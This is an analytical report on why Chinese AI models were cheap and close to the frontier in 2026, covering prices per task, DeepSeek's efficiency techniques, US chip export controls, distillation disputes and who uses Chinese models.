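| 17 July | GLM-5.2 | 51 | $0.32 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.21 |
| 17 July | Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.94 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.80 |
| 31 July | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50 | $0.03 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.05 |
| Mid-August | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52 | $0.11 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | $0.05 |
| Later, revised index | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35 | $0.22 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 35 | $0.09 |
| Later, revised index | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 40 | $0.27 | Grok 4.5 | 39 | $1.04 |

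Artificial Analysis changed the tasks during this period, so costs can be compared within a row but not always between rows. For example, Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, cost 31 cents per task in July and $1.04 on the revised index.

GLM-5.2 was the cheapest model at its level until the second week of July. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that three new American models then matched or beat its score for less money. Moonshot's Kimi K3, also released in July, cost about half as much as Opus 4.8. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored two points higher than Kimi K3 and cost only ten cents more per task, so Kimi K3's price advantage depended heavily on which American model it was compared with.

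An updated V4 Flash followed on 31 July. It cost 3 cents per task, compared with 5 cents for GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the saving at about 60 per cent, more than those rounded figures imply, and attributed much of it to DeepSeek's 98 per cent discount on cached input, compared with 90 per cent from most of the industry. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored the same as V4 Flash but cost 50 cents per task, roughly 17 times as much.

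DeepSeek lost its cost advantage over Luna within weeks, when it released a new V4 Pro in mid-August and raised the prices of all its models. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed* reported that V4 Flash rose to 11 cents per task and V4 Pro to 25 cents, while Luna, which scored within a point of both, stayed at 5 cents.

DeepSeek's new price list, *Models & Pricing*, set peak rates for seven hours each weekday, from 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time. Customers paid half the peak rate at all other times. At peak times, output from V4 Flash cost $1.32 per million tokens, nearly five times the July price. An office in New York or San Francisco would always have paid the lower rate during normal working hours.

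The later comparison in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs GPT-5.6 Luna* uses the peak rates, at which V4 Flash cost 22 cents per task and Luna cost 9. Off-peak, V4 Flash would have cost 11 cents. Luna would still have been slightly cheaper because it wrote far fewer tokens, about 24,000 per task compared with 62,000 for V4 Flash.

V4.1-Flash, released in September, also produces a lot of output, but its low prices more than make up for it. It used 89,000 output tokens per task to Grok 4.5's 27,000, yet cost about a quarter as much, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*. At list prices, output cost about 11 cents per task for V4.1-Flash and 16 cents for Grok. Most of the 77-cent difference in total cost per task therefore comes from input, for which SpaceXAI charged 30 cents per million cached tokens and DeepSeek charged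 0.6 cents.

The comparison with Grok 4.5 favors DeepSeek, however. On the same version of the index, Luna at its highest setting scored 38, two points lower than V4.1-Flash, but cost a third less, at 18 cents per task.

### Why the models are cheap to run

DeepSeek's technical reports describe in detail how the company reduced the cost of inference. DeepSeek had a strong reason to do so because American export controls limited the chips it could buy.

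The first technique is the mixture-of-experts design. Most layers of DeepSeek's models contain many small networks, called experts. A router sends each token to the few experts it scores highest, and the model combines their outputs with that of a shared expert, which processes every token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, or about 3 per cent, for each token. A model of the same size that used every parameter for every token would need roughly 33 times as much arithmetic.

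This design can leave chips idle while they wait for data, because the experts sit on many different chips and tokens have to travel between them and back. To reduce the waiting, DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, so that the chips can compute on one group while the data for the next is still on its way. The company measured speed gains of 50 to 73 per cent on general inference, in tests on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

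DeepSeek also made long texts cheaper to process. A model's attention mechanism compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons in each of the model's many layers. For a million tokens, that is half a trillion comparisons per layer. The model also stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, which make up the cache that the low input prices depend on.

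V4 alternates between two kinds of attention layer that shorten this record. One kind merges every four tokens into a single entry, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. A quick, rough calculation then selects the most relevant entries, and the full calculation uses only those. The other kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all of the roughly 7,800 entries that result. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because nearby words tend to matter most. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10 per cent of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed.

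V4.1-Flash has an even smaller cache. DeepSeek reports that the part that must stay in fast memory takes 890 bytes per token, a quarter of V4 Flash's figure, so a million tokens fit in less than a gigabyte. The longer-term cache on disk or in ordinary memory is an eighth of the size. A small cache is cheap to store and move, which is probably how DeepSeek can afford such a large discount on cached input.

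The company also split the 40 layers of V4.1-Flash into two halves. Most of the input passes only through the first half, and the second half works from the results, so the model uses half as many parameters to read a token as to write one. Agents read far more than they write, so the split reduces the computation for most of their tokens.

There is little sign that compression has made V4.1-Flash worse at using long documents. It scored 84 per cent on Artificial Analysis's test of reasoning over long texts, compared with 79 per cent for Grok 4.5.

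The third technique is low-precision arithmetic. Developers have commonly stored each number in a model in 16 bits. DeepSeek stores most of V4's cache in 8 bits. It stores the weights of the routed experts, which make up most of the model, in 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so DeepSeek rounds the weights during post-training to let the model adapt to the lost detail. For now, this mainly saves memory, because existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek says future chips could do it a third more efficiently.

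DeepSeek publishes its methods and some of its code, and American labs are free to copy them. The closed labs reveal much less about their models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the remaining price difference has technical causes.

### Rival hosts, margins and subsidies

Open weights also push prices down through competition. Artificial Analysis lists 15 companies that host V4 Flash, and none of them had to pay for its training. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists one host's prices as $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens, about a third less than DeepSeek charged in July. That host charges roughly half as much when customers can wait up to 24 hours for answers.

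However, Doubleword discounts cached input less than DeepSeek does, which changes the ranking. For the job in the earlier example, with 98 per cent of the input cached, V4 Flash would cost 3 cents at Doubleword. At DeepSeek it would have cost 2 cents in July, but about 4 cents off-peak and 9 cents at peak times after the August increase.

Hosts' prices are also indirect evidence about margins. Doubleword charged less than DeepSeek did in July for new input and output, and it has to pay for chips and electricity. Unless Doubleword is selling at a loss, DeepSeek's July prices for these probably covered the cost of running the model. This comparison doesn't show whether they also covered research and training. The August increase suggests that DeepSeek was either earning too little in July or attracting more customers than its chips could serve. The peak rates during Chinese office hours fit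 the second explanation well.

It is harder to tell whether state subsidies contribute, because price lists don't show whether a government has helped with cheap electricity, land or computing time. An unsubsidised business could charge these prices, given the savings described in the technical reports and the even lower prices at other hosts. DeepSeek also gave up its price lead over Luna in August, which a company selling below cost to win customers would have been reluctant to do.

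Thin margins are not unique to China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the summer that the company expected enough usage to pay for training without very high margins, according to Axios.

### American price cuts

A Chinese price advantage can shrink quickly. On 30 July, three weeks after launching GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI cut its price by 80 per cent, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The cost per task fell from 21 cents to 5. OpenAI also cut the price of its mid-sized model, Terra, by 20 per cent. It attributed both cuts to greater efficiency, including software for running its models that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to optimise. Competition may also have contributed, since Kimi K3 had come out two weeks earlier and Google had just released cheaper models.

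American companies have not cut all their prices. Anthropic kept its best models expensive through the July price war. In September OpenAI priced GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40 per cent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). No Chinese model available at the time performed at that level.

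Further down the scale, prices fall so fast that today's discount will not last long. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary with the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of five to ten times a year, and an earlier Epoch AI analysis found falls of nine to 900 times a year. The steepest falls in that analysis were the most recent and the least certain to continue.

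If prices fall 13-fold a year, a rival whose price is *k* times higher needs ln *k* / ln 13 years to reach today's cheaper price. That is a little over three months for a two-fold difference, and six and a half months for the four-fold difference between Grok 4.5 and the cheaper V4.1-Flash. Chinese prices can also fall in the meantime, so the rival may still be more expensive by then. Even so, a country or company signing a contract for several years has little reason to choose a supplier for its current price alone.

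By mid-November, American companies offered the cheapest models at most levels of ability. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. By Artificial Analysis's measure, OpenAI's models then made up most of the cost frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost per task.

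## How did Chinese labs keep pace with far less computing power?

The methods that made DeepSeek's models cheap to run also helped the company cope with a shortage of chips. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. Chinese labs stayed within months of their American rivals by getting more out of the chips they could buy, renting others abroad, moving some work to Huawei's chips, and training models on the answers of American ones, which is called distillation. DeepSeek has published its methods, but the figures for rented chips are rough estimates, and much of the public information about distillation comes from the American and Chinese governments, which have opposite interests.

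### The chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, issued the first broad controls on advanced chips and the machines for making them on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates about as fast as the H100, its flagship at the time, but has slower connections and so did not need a licence. A year later, BIS extended the controls to chips like the H800 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

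Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, for Chinese customers. In 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, which cost Nvidia billions of dollars in unsold stock. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a sign of how much the controls disrupted the market.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy for China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips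 case by case instead of presuming refusal. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. As of November, the United States still banned sales of its most advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

Permission to apply for a licence does not guarantee that a company gets one or buys any chips, and licensed sales do not seem to have mattered much by late 2026. In a newsletter on the American inputs that Chinese labs had relied on, Parekh (2026) listed smuggled Nvidia chips, rented Nvidia chips and the outputs of American models, but not licensed purchases. One commentator's list is weak evidence, and the volume of licensed deliveries remains unclear.

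### How large the gap is

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Cottier and Bye worked mainly from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the computers inside can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales record to estimate which chips were inside, assuming four months between sale and installation. They concluded that three of the buildings were running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000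 older 910Bs. That is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Comparing two sites does not show how much computing power each lab has, because Horinger probably serves many customers and Colossus 2 is an extreme case among American sites. But Huawei's chip sales also suggest that China has less computing power than the United States. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs up to March 2026, and they rate each at 0.76 of an H100. Together they would equal about 690,000 H100s, compared with more than 1.1 million for Colossus 2 alone. The 600,000 weaker 910Bs that Huawei had also sold would probably not make up the difference.

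A lab with far less computing power can still lag only briefly, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose that this requirement falls to a third each year and that the lab's own supply of computing power triples each year. Its effective computing power then grows ninefold a year, and it overcomes a tenfold handicap in ln 10 / ln 9 years, or a little over 12 months. At the same rates, a seven-month lag would correspond to a handicap of less than fourfold. These growth rates are only illustrative, but the calculation suggests that Chinese labs either had more computing power than sites like Horinger imply or had some other help.

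### Old chips, smuggled chips and rented chips

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s. It published V3 in December 2024, more than a year after BIS restricted the chip, so the 2023 rule did not stop a company that already had H800s from training a model that alarmed investors worldwide. But a company's existing chips fall behind as faster ones are released. Cottier and Bye rate Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 at about two and a half H100s each.

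Smuggling is harder to measure. In the best-known case, authorities suspect Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, ABC News reported. Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, including some in Malaysia. The US Justice Department is running a criminal investigation, which had not established by mid-November how many chips, if any, had reached China.

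Renting was possible because the controls applied to shipping chips, not to using them over the internet. A Chinese company could pay a Malaysian or Singaporean firm for time on chips that the firm owned. It could not freely buy the chips for a subsidiary abroad, because supplying any company with a Chinese parent required a licence, wherever the company was located. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this had been the rule since 2023.

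The Russian technology site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the computing power China rents abroad was equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026 and was forecast to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the 2026 figure is even roughly right, Chinese companies had more computing power from rented foreign chips than all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March could provide. That would help explain why the lag was so much shorter than a comparison of domestic data centres would suggest.

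### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS acted to restrict the renting of computing power on 16 November 2026, with a rule that took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based, or with a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts serving such customers on that scale. Centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face limits on future supplies.

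The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold, whether they are at one site or linked across several. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 used 2.788 million chip-hours, which would take about five months on 760 chips. V4 Pro's run would take about 15 months.

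The limit affects training more than inference. Training a large model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while a company can answer customers' questions from many small, unconnected data centres. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those choosing what a shopper or social media user sees next.

Under the rule, exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. BIS sees a high risk of diversion in those countries. The rule also makes it harder for designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. But it doesn't affect the chips Chinese labs already own, and it does little to limit those Huawei makes for them in China.

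The rule's effect will depend on whether data centres can find out who is behind their customers, and on whether BIS checks that they do. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Huawei's chips and better methods

Huawei cannot yet replace Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplied each company's chip performance by the number of chips it makes and found that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect large improvements by 2030 but doubt that Huawei will catch up, because export controls limit the most important ways it could expand.

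Inference is easier than training to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. A chip that only runs a finished model does not have to stay synchronized with thousands of others for weeks, and a failure loses one answer instead of interrupting a long training run. DeepSeek reports that it trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips and tested V4's inference methods on both Nvidia's and Huawei's. But Huawei designed the kind of server at Horinger for training as well as inference. Using Huawei chips to serve customers also frees Nvidia chips for training.

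Efficiency is the best-supported explanation, because DeepSeek has described methods such as mixture-of-experts in detail and other companies run the resulting models every day. But American labs can use the same methods, and if two labs are equally efficient, the one with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective computing power. A lab can use efficiency to catch up only if it improves faster than its rivals or can adopt some of what they have learned.

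### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an early example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

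Distillation appeals to labs short of chips because an American company does the computation needed to produce a good solution, and charges for it, but the Chinese lab can then train on that solution many times. The lab still needs chips for that training, and distillation cannot reproduce everything the American model can do. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

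Distillation is legal in itself and common everywhere. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict how others can use their models' outputs to build competing models, so the dispute is mainly about permission and scale. Both companies accused Chinese firms of large-scale distillation early in 2026, and the White House made the same accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

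The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The three US agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained this way.

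China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and that distillation was a normal and neutral technique (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). It added that American companies had distilled Chinese models too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. This differs somewhat from what the Chinese firms are accused of, because developers who publish weights generally invite others to build on them, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not.

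The agencies' account contains at least one error. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later DeepSeek models, and they may hold records they cannot publish. Still, the error is a reason for caution about the other details.

A US official told Reuters that the government believes distillation is the main reason for the narrow gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and both sides have something to gain. If distillation is the main cause, American labs could restore their lead by guarding their models better. If it is one of several, Chinese labs deserve more of the credit and would be harder to stop.

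The amount of data partly supports both views. Ten billion tokens would be only 0.03 per cent of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, so American answers cannot have supplied most of what the model knows. A teacher model's answers also contain nothing about how to shrink a model's cache or spread its experts across chips. But a small number of good examples can matter a great deal in post-training for skills such as coding and tool use, and Chinese models have come closest to American ones in some of these. Distillation probably took months off the lag in some skills, but on the public evidence it is safer to call it one of several causes. A convincing test would compare two versions of the same model, trained with and without the American data, and no lab has published one for a frontier model.

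### Did the controls make Chinese AI more open?

Jin and colleagues argue that the controls also raise the value of models that anyone can copy and adapt, because a foreign government can cut off chips or closed models. Chinese policy documents do connect openness with technological self-reliance, and also with attracting developers and setting standards.

To test the idea, they counted "forks" on GitHub, the website where most programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes under their own account. The study covers the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. After these events, weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by an average of 0.143 per project, or one extra fork for every seven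 projects, among developers whom the researchers associated with China. The rise was 0.012 per project among those they associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the events that directly restricted advanced chips, as would be expected if the idea were right.

These figures compare groups of developers, not Chinese and American models. A programmer in Beijing who copied Meta's Llama would count on the Chinese side. The researchers did not know where developers lived, so they assigned each fork to a country by the hour of the day, counting everything before 18:00 as Chinese and the rest as American. GitHub records events in Universal Time, so the "Chinese" hours probably included the whole European working day and the morning in New York. Because the Chinese window was three times as long as the American one, an equal increase in interest worldwide could have produced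 about three times as large a rise on the Chinese side. The measured Chinese rise was 12 times the American one, so the longer window alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

The timing of the events also makes the results harder to interpret. The study measures each change against the week before the event. For the controls of 7 October 2022, that week largely coincides with China's National Day holiday, when many programmers are away, so some increase afterwards was likely anyway. DeepSeek released V3 in the same month as the December 2024 controls, and the release of a famous model also leads people to copy code. Jin and colleagues partly address these problems by making the same comparison for projects unrelated to language models. This removes the effect of a holiday on programming in general, but not the effect of a surge of interest in AI. The study also covers only four events,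 which is a small sample even if it includes many projects.

Their evidence from research papers has a similar weakness. After the 2022 controls, the number of Chinese papers on saving computing power rose relative to American ones. But Chinese AI research as a whole was also growing faster than American research, so the difference could have widened even if the share of Chinese papers on efficiency had not changed.

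The study by Jin and colleagues gives good evidence that openness and the controls grew together, but it mostly describes an association and is only weak evidence that one caused the other. Even a perfect count of forks would measure developers' interest, not companies' reasons for publishing weights. China was encouraging open innovation in 2015, long before the controls, and Meta published Llama without any shortage of chips. The controls could plausibly have encouraged openness, since a lab with too few chips to serve the whole world can still win users by letting others host its model. But tighter controls do not always go with more openness. Alibaba, for example, launched Qwen4-Max without weights on the day BIS announced the remote access rule.

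The study also found that Chinese and American researchers mention Chinese open models in their papers at similar rates. Companies in both countries refer to models from both, with a modest preference for their own country's. Volunteers also improve the models. Among 1,981 open models from the two countries, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat official releases of similar size, especially among small models. Some of that advantage is probably luck, because the best of 1,792 attempts will score well on any fixed test partly by chance.

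American patents are the exception, as they often mention ChatGPT, Claude and Llama but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance departments discourage companies from naming Chinese models, and that patents therefore understate the models' commercial use. Publication delays may also explain part of the absence, because the US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing. Few applications written since R1 made DeepSeek famous could have appeared by mid-2026.

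### Slowed, redirected or both?

Chinese models lagged the frontier by an average of about seven months from 2023 to 2025, and the gap then shrank, so chip export controls did not stop China from following closely. The controls may still have kept it from drawing level, but nobody can observe how Chinese labs would have done without them. DeepSeek's peak-hour prices suggest a shortage of chips, and a company with fewer chips can also try fewer experiments before committing to a large training run.

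The remote access rule came too late to explain why the gap widened in autumn 2026. Chinese labs had trained Kimi K3.1 Pro and the other models in the autumn comparisons before the rule existed, and their foreign suppliers still have until February to obtain licences. The American labs' new models contributed to the wider gap, and older chip controls and stronger defences against distillation may have contributed too.

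The export controls' effect on where Chinese companies got their computing power is easier to see than any delay the controls caused. Chinese companies rented computing power abroad on a scale that would make little sense if they could have bought the same chips at home, and Huawei gained customers who might otherwise have preferred Nvidia. Most likely, the controls slowed Chinese labs by an unknown number of months, and the labs recovered part of that time through routes the controls left open.

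In November the US government and American labs acted against smuggling, renting and distillation at the same time, as Parekh describes, which should make it easier to measure how much these routes helped Chinese labs. If they helped as much as the estimates imply, and if BIS enforces its rule, Chinese labs' lag should grow for models they begin training after February 2027. If enforcement holds but the lag doesn't grow, Huawei's chips and the labs' own methods contributed more than US officials think.

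## Who uses Chinese models, and for what?

Developers download Chinese open-weight models more often than American ones, and Chinese models handle most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models from one account. But American companies collect most of the money. Users of Chinese models include San Francisco start-ups, a Ugandan language project and, judging by procurement records, parts of the Chinese armed forces.

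### What each measure counts

No single number shows how widely people use a model, and each of the usual ones leaves something out.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for a model's files, usually on Hugging Face | Copies from other sites, and how much anyone uses a copy |
| Derivative models | Modified versions that developers upload | Modified versions that companies keep to themselves |
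| Routing traffic | Tokens passing through a service such as OpenRouter | Purchases direct from developers or clouds, consumer apps, models on users' own machines |
| Enterprise spending | What companies pay for models | Use that costs little or nothing |
| Payment records | Whether a company paid a given supplier that month | Free downloads, and Chinese models bought from American hosts |
| Surveys | What managers report about their organisations | Use that managers don't know about |

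Download figures are the most quoted measure of use and the hardest to interpret. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, 942 million of them for Qwen, and the American models had 723 million. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so a company's automatic software tests can add hundreds of downloads without anybody using the model, while a bank that copies a model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one.

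China's lead in downloads is largely a lead in small models, which are far from the frontier. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models of six rival developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. But the order changes among large models when Lambert and Brand adjust for size and time since release. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times the download benchmark for their size class, while China's DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell well short of it.

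The newest download figures, from August 2026, show that Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face put Google at 418 million and Meta at 227 million for the year so far. The Alibaba figure is more than three times what Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen since late 2023, so it probably covers many more models. More cautiously, Hugging Face's spring report (2026) put Chinese models at 41 per cent of downloads over the previous year, the largest share of any country.

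Derivatives are better evidence of use, because making one takes some work. By August, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives and Google's models had 82,506, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. Many derivatives are just compressed copies of the original model, and nobody knows how many have regular users.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

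OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78 per cent of the tokens on its platform in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports that seven of the ten biggest open-weight developers on the platform are Chinese, and that these seven had 83 per cent of open-weight traffic over the year and 87 per cent in the last eight weeks. Multiplying 87 per cent by 78 per cent gives Chinese open models roughly two thirds of all tokens on the platform.

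For the week before, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported a lower figure of 53 per cent, with 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens going to Chinese models and 19 trillion to American ones. It classified only the nine most popular models by country, and the remaining 80 trillion tokens went to models further down the list, so 53 per cent is a minimum.

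Token counts also overstate some kinds of work. Agents resend a job's history with each request, so their average request on OpenRouter in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a request from a person. By November, agents accounted for 79 per cent of tokens but only 21 per cent of requests. A cheap model used for long coding jobs can therefore account for most of the tokens while handling a minority of the requests.

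OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They are mostly developers who can switch models by changing a line of code and have good reason to look for the lowest price. Open-weight models have a much smaller share in American companies as a whole.

### Why American companies take most of the revenue

The best estimate of what companies spend comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm (*2026*, 2026). It found that open models' share of usage in American companies rose from 11 to 19 per cent in the year to September. Their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 per cent, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (2026).

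Price accounts for nearly all of the difference. Companies paid an average of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. With 19 per cent of the tokens at the lower price and 81 per cent at the higher one, the open models' share of spending should be

(0.19 × 0.13) / (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4 per cent,

which is what Menlo found. The same arithmetic works on OpenRouter, where closed models handle about a fifth of the tokens and take nearly three quarters of the money. That implies a price per token roughly ten times as high.

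Companies pay so much more because they buy the strongest models for the work they value most. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) used payment records from Ramp, which handles business expenses, and found that four model lines from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5 per cent of AI spending in October. One per cent of businesses supplied 80 per cent of the two companies' revenue from Ramp's customers. This concentration makes the American companies' revenue less secure than it looks, because the heaviest spenders also save the most by moving routine work to cheaper models.

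Chinese models accounted for 89 per cent of American companies' spending on open models, with Kimi at 61 per cent, DeepSeek at 15, GLM at 11 and Qwen at 3. Open models made up only 4 per cent of the companies' spending on all models, so the Chinese share of the total was about 3.6 per cent, though Chinese newspapers put the 89 per cent in their headlines. Not all of that money reaches China, because when an American company buys Kimi from an American host, the host takes the payment and Moonshot gets only what its licence or a separate deal entitles it to. The ranking also depends on the measure, with Qwen leading in downloads, DeepSeek on OpenRouter and Kimi in American companies' spending.

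Menlo's figures rest partly on a survey of about 400 American decision-makers in September. Open models are a small part of companies' budgets, so the split among them is less certain than the total. Menlo also invests in Anthropic, which it ranks first with 55 per cent of companies' API spending. Anthropic also comes first in Ramp's records, which don't depend on memory. In October, 44.8 per cent of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI.

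A company that downloaded Qwen for free would barely show up in Ramp's records, though. Surveys have the opposite weakness and tend to show more use than payment records do. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares a McKinsey survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use in their organisations, with Ramp's data, in which 55.9 per cent of businesses paid for any AI product in September. Neither figure shows how many organisations use a Chinese model.

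### American start-ups and software companies

Lindy, an AI start-up in San Francisco with 25 employees, was paying more for Anthropic's API than for its entire staff. In June 2026 it replaced Claude with DeepSeek V4 as its default model. The company reported that its inference costs fell by about 95 per cent and that requests succeeded as often as before, though answers took slightly longer, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026).

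Coinbase, a listed cryptocurrency exchange, switched more selectively. It made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default for all its engineers and moved routine jobs such as code review and document summaries off the leading American models. Its AI spending fell by nearly half even as its token use kept growing. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither company has published a detailed comparison of quality.

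Other American companies build Chinese models into their products. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer-service chatbots. Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The American host Fireworks ran the model while Cursor post-trained it, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Cursor's customers may never learn that they are using a model built on a Chinese one, and they might not show up in a count of public derivatives or a list of payments to Moonshot. American patents hardly ever name Chinese models, so they can miss this use too.

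Few companies post-train models as Cursor does. In Menlo's survey, only 10 per cent of AI developers did any post-training, up from 6 per cent in 2025, and 91 per cent of those that did relied on outside partners. Most American customers are probably attracted to Chinese models by the price, and have the option of modifying them later.

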